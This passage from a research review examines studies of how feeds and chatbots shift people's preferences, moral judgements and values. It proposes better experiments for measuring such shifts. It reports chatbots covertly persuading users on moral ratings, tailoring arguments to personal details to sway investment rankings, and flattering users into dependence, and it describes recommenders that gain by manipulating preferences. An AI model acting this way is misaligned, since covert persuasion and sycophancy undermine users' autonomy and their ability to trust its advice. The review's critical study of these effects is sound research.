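Other researchers have changed the order of posts within an algorithmic feed. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) did this on X with 1,256 people and a browser extension in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*. The study appeared in *Science* in 2025. After three days of normal use, the extension either pushed down posts that expressed partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes, or added more of them, for a week. On a scale from 0 to 100, people who saw fewer such posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party than their control group, and people who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder.

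About three-quarters of participants said they had noticed no effect on their experience of X, so most were unaware of the influence. Their emotions also changed while they scrolled, with anger shifting by about 5 points on a 100-point scale, but by the final survey any effect on emotions was too small to detect.

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five alternative rankings on Facebook, Reddit and X with 9,386 people over six months. One moved up posts that showed qualities such as compassion and curiosity, and another added posts from reliable news organisations. Together, the five reduced an index of affective polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations and narrowed the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other party by 1.5 degrees. They had no detectable effect on well-being, news knowledge or support for partisan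 violence.

The change after six months was not obviously larger than the change after one week, which is some evidence against small effects of a feed adding up over time. But the two studies changed feeds in different ways, and Stray and colleagues could not alter what people saw on their phones. Neither study shows how long the effects last, because participants answered the final survey while the new ranking was still running or a day after it ended.

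### A campaign to get people to bed

On one of China's largest short-video platforms, a campaign to reduce late-night use increased it. For about a week in spring 2022, the platform boosted videos in which 28 celebrities told viewers it was time to sleep. The boost applied between 1 and 5 a.m. to a random 10 per cent of users, and stopped for each user once a reminder had appeared in their feed. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 others.

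During the campaign, late-night use was 14.75 per cent higher among the users with the boost, and their total use was 2.18 per cent higher. Eight weeks later, their late-night use was still 3.6 per cent higher. Only 18 per cent of the users with the boost had received a reminder, compared with 2 per cent of the others. If the reminders caused the whole difference in late-night use during the campaign, they nearly doubled it among the people they reached. That would be a surprisingly large effect for one video of less than thirty seconds, and it would need to be replicated on other platforms before anyone relied on its size.

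Luo and colleagues attribute the increase to the feedback loop. Before the campaign, they suggest, the recommender underestimated how much some users liked celebrity content. It rarely showed them any, so it had little chance to correct the error. The campaign showed them a celebrity, they watched, and their reactions became training data. After retraining, the recommender showed them more videos about games, anime and sport, and a smaller proportion about books and cars. The categories that gained most tended to be those that users who liked celebrity content already saw.

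On this account, the system discovered a preference that users already had and did not create a new one. To test this, Luo and colleagues split viewing into two parts:

videos played = videos recommended × share of recommended videos played.

The share played rose in almost all categories, with no clear link to celebrity content. If the reminders had worked like advertisements and given people a taste for celebrity culture, it should have risen most in related categories. Luo and colleagues take this to mean that the recommender became better at choosing videos within each category. Viewing of live broadcasts, which the short-video recommender doesn't select, did not increase, so it seems unlikely that people grew fonder of the app in general.

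These results make a sudden craze for celebrities an unlikely explanation, but they don't show that people's preferences stayed the same. After weeks of better-chosen videos, some users may have become keener on watching late at night, which would also raise the share played in almost every category. Luo and colleagues argue that users acting out of habit would have repeated their old viewing patterns instead of watching a different mix of videos. But users could have formed a habit of staying up while the recommender changed what they watched. The platform could have tested this by showing both groups an identical feed after the campaign and checking whether the first group still watched more, which would mean that the people had changed.

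What people watch late at night may also differ from what they want on reflection. Luo and colleagues had no surveys or measures of well-being, so they can't say whether users were glad to have stayed up. If Alice watched celebrity videos until four and regretted it at seven, the recommender had found a temptation she already had. An assistant that discounted only the preferences it had created would have no reason to avoid serving that temptation, even though it would leave Alice as tired as a created preference would.

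### Estimating the effects before release

Companies usually learn about such effects only after they have released a system. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) proposed predicting them in advance. A company would train a model on past recommendations and choices to predict how people's preferences respond to what they see. The company would then run a new recommender on simulated users and compare their preferences with a baseline.

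They used two baselines. One is the preferences people start with, u₀. The other is the preferences they would develop if the recommender picked items at random, uᵣ, which stands in for having no recommender at all. The penalised recommender tries to maximise

r(uₜ) + r(u₀) + r(uᵣ),

where r(u) measures how well the items people choose suit the preferences u, and uₜ is what they want at the time. It therefore loses points if it changes people so that they enjoy things that neither baseline self would have enjoyed.

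Carroll and colleagues tested this on simulated people whose preferences are directions on a circle. They tend to adopt preferences that they expect the feed to satisfy. Their choices are also more predictable when their preferences point in some directions, so a recommender that plans ahead can gain by shifting their preferences toward those directions. The table shows average scores over 1,000 simulated histories. Totals differ slightly from the sums because of rounding.

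| Recommender | Current preferences | Initial preferences | Random-feed preferences | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looks one step ahead, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Plans ahead, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Looks one step ahead, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Plans ahead, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Without a penalty, the recommender that planned ahead scored best on the preferences people had at the time and worst on the other two standards. With the penalty, its score on their initial preferences rose from about zero to 6.21, while its score on the preferences they had at the time fell by almost 30 per cent. Carroll and colleagues call that drop slight, but a company that depends on engagement might disagree.

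These figures rely on the simulated people's true preferences, which no company can observe. When Carroll and colleagues estimated the preferences from behaviour, the total for the recommender that planned ahead without a penalty was 8.91 instead of 6.33. That was still well below the penalised version's 14.87, but the estimate missed a good part of the damage.

The simulation can't show whether real recommenders shift people's preferences, or by how much. Carroll and colleagues chose how their simulated people change, and they chose a setting where a recommender does better by manipulating them. They expect real people to be more complicated, partly because people's beliefs about the world also affect what they want. In the simulation, a "preference" is only whatever explains a person's next choice, so it can't represent something like the value Alice places on her health.

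The method would also need a reliable way to infer preferences from clicks. In the sleep-reminder experiment, people's viewing changed, but it is unclear whether their preferences did. A model that got this wrong would either penalise a recommender that had only learned what someone already liked or fail to penalise one that had changed them. The random baseline is also questionable, since someone without a feed doesn't watch random videos and might go for a walk instead.

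### From feeds to assistants

An assistant with a memory can create a similar loop without retraining. Suppose it suggests soup three times, and Alice accepts because she is busy. It notes that she likes soup and suggests it more often, which gives her more chances to accept. If its memory records only what she accepted, it will mistake the effect of its own suggestions for her preferences.

Some of the asymmetry on X would probably carry over to assistants. After a summer of being soothed by her assistant, Alice may have a favourite burger restaurant and friends she meets there on Fridays. She would keep both even if she deleted the assistant's notes or switched to another. A trial that compares two versions of an assistant should therefore enrol new users, because existing ones may already have changed.

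The size of these effects is much harder to apply to assistants. A feed selects from what other people have posted, while an assistant writes for Alice alone, can answer her objections and may remember what has frightened her. This could make it more persuasive, a possibility that experiments with chatbots have begun to test. But people often open an assistant to get something done, and they may see far less from it than from a typical feed on the Chinese platform, which shows roughly 400 videos a day. The experiments that measured attitudes also dealt mainly with American politics, which many people have firm opinions about and hear about from many other sources. The longest of these experiments ran for six months, while someone may use an assistant for decades.

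Like the imagined trial of soothing, these experiments give only averages. A shift of 0.12 standard deviations could mean that everyone moved slightly, or that one person in ten moved by 1.2 standard deviations and the rest did not move.

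## Do conversations with chatbots change what people value?

A chatbot can change what someone decides today, how they judge a particular case, or what they value in general. For example, Alice might order a burger because her assistant made it sound good, come to think that one burger does no harm, or stop caring about her health. Researchers have a good deal of evidence about decisions and judgements but very little about values. In 2026, two experiments came close to measuring a change in values, and their results seem to conflict.

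### A chatbot told to stay neutral

Rahman and colleagues found that a "thinking partner" briefly shifted people's priorities. They asked 200 American adults to advise three strangers, whose dilemmas came from real Reddit posts. In one, someone had to choose between a better-paid job elsewhere and staying with a partner in a city they both liked. After writing each piece of advice, participants read short descriptions of people with various values and rated from 1 to 6 how well each description fitted them. Each round used a different third of Schwartz's 57-item questionnaire, so nobody answered the same item twice.

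Only the second round involved AI. In it, 150 people discussed the dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes, and the other 50 read a fixed AI-written text restating the considerations in the post. The chatbots were instructed not to advocate any values or recommend a decision, and their instructions didn't name any values.

The main outcome was a score for personal focus:

(4 × openness + 3 × self-enhancement) / 7 − (conservation + self-transcendence) / 2.

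Openness covers independence and novelty, self-enhancement covers achievement and power, conservation covers security and tradition, and self-transcendence covers concern for others. Rahman and colleagues measured each relative to the person's own average rating, so that someone who rates everything highly doesn't seem to value everything more than other people do.

Personal focus rose by 0.43 points after a chat with ChatGPT, 0.38 with Claude and 0.31 with Gemini, relative to the people who only read. Self-enhancement accounted for most of the rise, and participants did not report caring much less about others. After participants handled the next dilemma without AI, the differences shrank to between −0.06 and 0.08. With 50 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a small remaining shift.

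The conversation itself may not have caused the shift. People who chatted spent almost four minutes longer on the task than people who read, and the chatbots could raise new points, unlike the fixed text. Rahman and colleagues suspect that the three chatbots share an individualistic outlook, which would explain why they moved people in the same direction. But all three dilemmas set the writer's own plans against the wishes or needs of a partner or family, and a conversation that starts from the writer's problem might favour the writer.

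Adults' values usually shift slowly over years, so a ten-minute chat about a stranger's job offer is unlikely to have changed anyone's lasting values much. It more likely changed which values people had in mind when they filled in the questionnaire.

A brief shift in values can still matter if someone makes a decision while it lasts. If Alice discusses every important choice with her assistant, such shifts could affect most of those choices without changing her lasting values. If the assistant updates its notes right after a chat, it might also save a passing emphasis as one of her values. Rahman and colleagues suggest measuring values before a conversation or checking them again later.

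### A chatbot told to persuade

Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) reached a more alarming conclusion in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*. They showed 53 people, mostly students, eight mildly immoral events, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. Participants rated each event from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral), talked to a chatbot for five minutes and rated the event again. For four of the events, the chatbot discussed the event and tried to change participants' ratings without telling them. For the other four, it chatted about neutral topics, such as whether they preferred cats or dogs. Two weeks later, 47 of the participants rated all eight events again.

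The chatbot tried to lower ratings above 5 and raise ratings below 5. When it argued for leniency, the average rating fell from 7.48 to 6.98 and was 6.81 after two weeks. When it argued for strictness, the average rose from 3.19 to 4.44 and was 4.67 after two weeks, although only 26 people had given any rating low enough to count. Average ratings barely changed after neutral chats.

Regression to the mean could produce the same pattern, because the chatbot always pushed high first ratings down and low ones up. Suppose Alice usually rates the manager about 7, but her answers vary by a point either way. If she happens to say 8, her next answer will probably be lower, whatever anyone tells her in between. That ordinary variation would look like successful persuasion. The average change in the neutral chats wouldn't reveal the effect, since high ratings that drift down and low ratings that drift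 up cancel out.

Teng and colleagues answer this by splitting the neutral condition into events that people had first rated above 5 and events they had first rated below 5. Neither set of ratings changed significantly over the five minutes, while the ratings the chatbot had targeted did. This is fairly good evidence of an immediate effect. But someone who has just talked about cats can easily remember and repeat the number they gave five minutes ago, while someone who has just discussed the manager has a reason to reconsider it. A chatbot that discussed the event without taking a side would have been a better comparison.

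Teng and colleagues' answer is weaker for the two-week result. Between the second rating and the last, high ratings in the neutral condition fell significantly, which they attribute to regression to the mean. The ratings that the chatbot had lowered stayed about the same, which they take as evidence that the persuasion lasted. But together these results also mean that the gap between the two conditions narrowed. To show a lasting effect, they would need to show that the targeted ratings fell further from first to last than similar ratings in the neutral condition, and they don't report that comparison.

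People's judgements after two weeks differed from their first ones, but it is unclear how much of the difference the chatbot caused. A future experiment could avoid this problem by choosing the direction of persuasion at random, regardless of the first rating. Teng and colleagues describe the effect as growing stronger, but the targeted ratings did not change significantly between the second rating and the last.

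Participants found the persuasive and neutral chatbots equally likeable and convincing, and Teng and colleagues infer that people were unaware of the influence. That is plausible, but asking participants directly whether they had noticed any steering would have been a better test.

### Why one effect faded and the other seemed to last

Even if the two-week effect is real, the two results are compatible. One difference is that Teng and colleagues' chatbot had a goal and chose its arguments to reach it. Other deliberate attempts to change minds have also had lasting effects. Rahman and colleagues cite a 30-minute exercise, designed to make people care more about others, that had effects still detectable four weeks later. In another experiment, conversations with an AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by about 20 per cent for two months.

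The two experiments also measured different things. Despite their paper's title, Teng and colleagues measured judgements of particular cases, which can change even if values don't. Someone who values fairness as much as ever may judge the manager less harshly after considering that the relative might have been under pressure at home. The ratings of how much punishment people deserved support this reading. If participants had come to care less about fairness, one might expect these ratings to change too, but they showed no consistent lasting effect. However, Teng and colleagues point out that their chatbot's instructions targeted immorality, not punishment.

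Finally, participants in the Hong Kong experiment judged the same eight events each time, so they could remember their last answer or an argument about the manager. The American participants were given a new dilemma and new questionnaire items.

An experiment could distinguish a change in people's values from the memory of an argument. Researchers would randomly assign people to a neutral or a persuasive chatbot. Two weeks later, they would give participants the original cases, some new cases that raise the same issue, and a general questionnaire about values. If only judgements of the original cases had changed, participants would have remembered an argument. If their answers to the new cases and the questionnaire had also changed, it would be much more reasonable to say that their values had changed.

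### Advice that changes decisions

Changing a decision seems to be easier. In *Annie, Are You Okay?*, Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026) asked 240 American investors to rank three anonymized drug companies. Each investor discussed the ranking with a chatbot that argued for one of the six possible orders, then ranked the companies again. The researchers chose the chatbot's order independently of the investor's, which avoids the main flaw in the moral experiment.

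For half of the investors, the chatbot tied its arguments to personal details such as their job, age, income, household and values. It might tell someone that they would "rather own something that lasts than chase a quick flip". In this group, 59.2 per cent changed their ranking, compared with 35.0 per cent of the others, and the group's rankings moved further towards the chatbot's. Matching the chatbot's style of speech to the person's personality had no reliable effect.

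The personal details did not measurably change how people rated the chatbot's intelligence, trustworthiness or correctness, although people said they felt more influenced. A company that checked only user ratings would have missed the effect on decisions. An assistant with a long memory can use many such details whenever it gives advice.

This influence didn't require any change in values. The chatbot presented one ranking as the one that fitted the values people already had. That ranking was arbitrary, so the chatbot could have used the same values to defend a different one. However, personal details did not significantly change how likely people said they were to invest in each company, or how confident they were in their ranking.

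Biased writing assistants can change attitudes too. In research that Rahman, Sadek and Desai review, people who wrote with an assistant that favoured one side of a debate later reported attitudes closer to that side. Most didn't notice the influence, and warnings didn't reduce it. Interactive suggestions had more effect than the same suggestions shown as fixed text. One possible reason is that people partly infer what they think from what they have written. If Alice's assistant drafts a message telling her sister that Alice has made peace with her eating habits, sending the message might help Alice accept them.

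*Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs* (Dolan, 2026) describes research in which even accurate AI summaries of history, given in answer to neutral questions, subtly shifted readers' opinions. PsyPost's *Just a few chats with a biased AI* describes an experiment with 299 Democrats and Republicans in which conversations with politically biased chatbots also changed opinions. Like the writing experiments, these studies concern opinions on particular issues, which usually change more easily than values.

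### Flattering advice

An assistant can also influence people by agreeing with them, which researchers call sycophancy. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports two experiments with 1,604 people, some of whom discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Those who talked to a flattering version were less willing to repair the relationship afterward.

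A later experiment on a related question had a different result. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) had 1,099 people discuss conflict scenarios with a flattering or a neutral chatbot. After one conversation, the flattering chatbot had not made people blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. Blame and willingness to apologise are different, so this finding and the earlier one may both be right, but it is too early to say that flattery generally worsens people's moral judgement.

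Ibrahim and colleagues also ran a three-week trial in which they randomly assigned 1,364 people to a flattering chatbot, a neutral one, one that challenged their views, or no chatbot. Those with a chatbot discussed personal matters with it every other day. By the end, people with the flattering version were nearly as inclined to ask it for advice as to ask close friends and family. They rated their satisfaction with their social lives at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group, though they spent no less time with other people. Their intellectual humility did not change.

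The trial didn't measure values, but it is relevant to whether someone could recover from a bad influence. Alice's friends might tell her that her new attitude to food is unlike her. If she talks to them less about such things because her assistant is more soothing, she has fewer chances to reconsider. The chatbots kept no memory between conversations, yet people with the flattering version still felt increasingly understood. An assistant that remembered them might have a larger effect, though nobody tested that.

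People may also choose this influence for themselves. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 other people try all three chatbots without labels, 54.6 per cent most wanted to continue with the flattering one. They were more likely than the others to say it understood them best. People who chose the challenging one tended to cite its objectivity.

### Moral verdicts in real conversations

Experiments assign people a topic and a chatbot, so they can't show how often such influence arises in ordinary use. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. To protect privacy, language models read the conversations. One model removed clearly irrelevant conversations, such as most technical work, and another rated the rest from "none" to "severe" on several kinds of risk. On a test set, over 95 per cent of the second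 model's ratings were within one level of a human's.

One of these risks was "value judgment distortion potential", in which a user hands moral judgements over to the assistant. The risk is mild if the user occasionally asks for the assistant's opinion, and severe if they say they trust only its ethical guidance. Severe cases made up between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 conversations. Moderate or severe risks of any kind, including distorted beliefs and delegated actions, appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1 per cent of those about software.

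In a typical case, a user described a partner's behaviour and asked, "Am I wrong?" The assistant called the partner "toxic" or "manipulative" and told the user to leave, without asking what they wanted from the relationship. Users almost always asked for these verdicts and rarely disputed them.

Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs, such as regret, that a distortion had actually happened. They found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048 per cent of conversations and of actions against the user's own values in 0.018 per cent. They found no distorted value judgements, but this is weak evidence that none occurred, because the method could detect one only if the user recognised it and mentioned it in the same conversation. The contented Alice would have done neither. The method could also count a distortion that never happened, since someone can ask an assistant whether their sister behaved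 badly and then ignore the answer. The study treats each conversation separately, so it can't show whether anyone's values changed from one month to the next.

In a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. Those with signs of actual distortion in values or actions got a lower share, presumably because users expressed regret in many of them. Training on such ratings could therefore reward an assistant for passing moral judgement, as long as users didn't regret it before rating the conversation. Sharma and colleagues tested a model that Anthropic uses to score answers in training, and found that selecting answers by its scores had little effect on how common disempowering replies were.

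### The longest studies so far

No published study seems to have tracked people's values over months or years of chatbot use. The longest study of chatbot users appears to be *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). It surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented characters, and surveyed 439 of them again about 12 months later. The surveys covered how intensively people used chatbots, how much they confided in them, how much time they spent with other people, and their well-being.

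Zhang and colleagues found that people who used chatbots intensively at the start of the study tended to do so a year later, and that this continued use was associated with spending less time with other people and slightly lower well-being. The researchers did not assign anyone to use a chatbot, and they measured later use, time with others and well-being in the same survey, so the association may exist because lonely people turned to chatbots more. Nearly two-thirds of the original participants did not return, and they may have changed differently from those who did.

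Randomised trials have been much shorter. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) followed 981 people for four weeks and measured loneliness, contact with other people and dependence on the chatbot. As *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) points out, the trial had no group without a chatbot, so changes over the month may have had nothing to do with chatbots. Some other studies lasted longer but were small. One followed 28 new users of the companion app Replika for 12 weeks.

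Researchers have tracked people's values for less than an hour, their moral judgements for two weeks, and their well-being for a year. The existing studies therefore don't show how people's values change over years of using an assistant that remembers them.

### A trial lasting several years

*Does AI Use Make People More Conservative or More Progressive?* proposes a trial that would randomly assign 600 to 900 adults to ordinary use of a chatbot, use of one that must present several perspectives, or no access to that chatbot. Researchers would survey their political attitudes at the start, after three months and after six months. The proposal acknowledges that people in the group without access might use other chatbots. In a five-year trial, this would be almost impossible to prevent.

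A longer trial should therefore mainly compare versions of an assistant. One group might get an assistant that remembers them, and another the same assistant without memory. A second comparison could test a reassuring style against a plainly factual one. Gauthier and colleagues had to pay people to stay on their assigned feed, but a company could build the assignment into its product for volunteers. The company would have to keep each person's assigned features fixed when it replaced the underlying model, which would probably happen many times during the trial.

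Researchers would measure participants' values before they started using their assistant and every six months afterward. Each measurement would come at least several days after any long conversation, to avoid picking up the temporary shift that Rahman, Sadek and Desai found. Researchers would need Schwartz's full questionnaire, plus questions about narrower concerns it can miss, such as health or religion. Participants' real decisions, and reports from friends who didn't know which assistant the participant had, would help show whether a change went beyond questionnaire answers.

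The trial would have to be large. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of *d* standard deviations between two groups, researchers need about

n = 15.7(1 − r²) / d²

people in each group, where *r* is the correlation between a person's first and last scores. Suppose they want to detect a difference of 0.1, slightly less than the shift in political opinions on X. With a correlation of 0.7, roughly what Vecchione and colleagues found over four years, they need about 800 people per group at the end. If only a quarter stay for the whole trial, they have to recruit 3,200 per group.

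Researchers should compare how far and in which direction people moved from their starting values, as well as group averages. A flattering assistant might make traditional users more traditional and adventurous users more adventurous, leaving the average unchanged. Regression to the mean would affect every group equally because people would be assigned to assistants at random.

After five years, everyone could switch to the same assistant for six months before a final survey. If the difference between groups disappeared, the assistant had probably been influencing people only while they used it. If the difference remained, their values had changed in a more lasting way, though this would not show whether the change was legitimate. To learn more about that, researchers could tell a random half of each group which version they had used and how it had affected people on average, then ask everyone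 about their values again. If the people who heard this moved back towards their earlier values and the others did not, the influence had partly depended on people not knowing about it.
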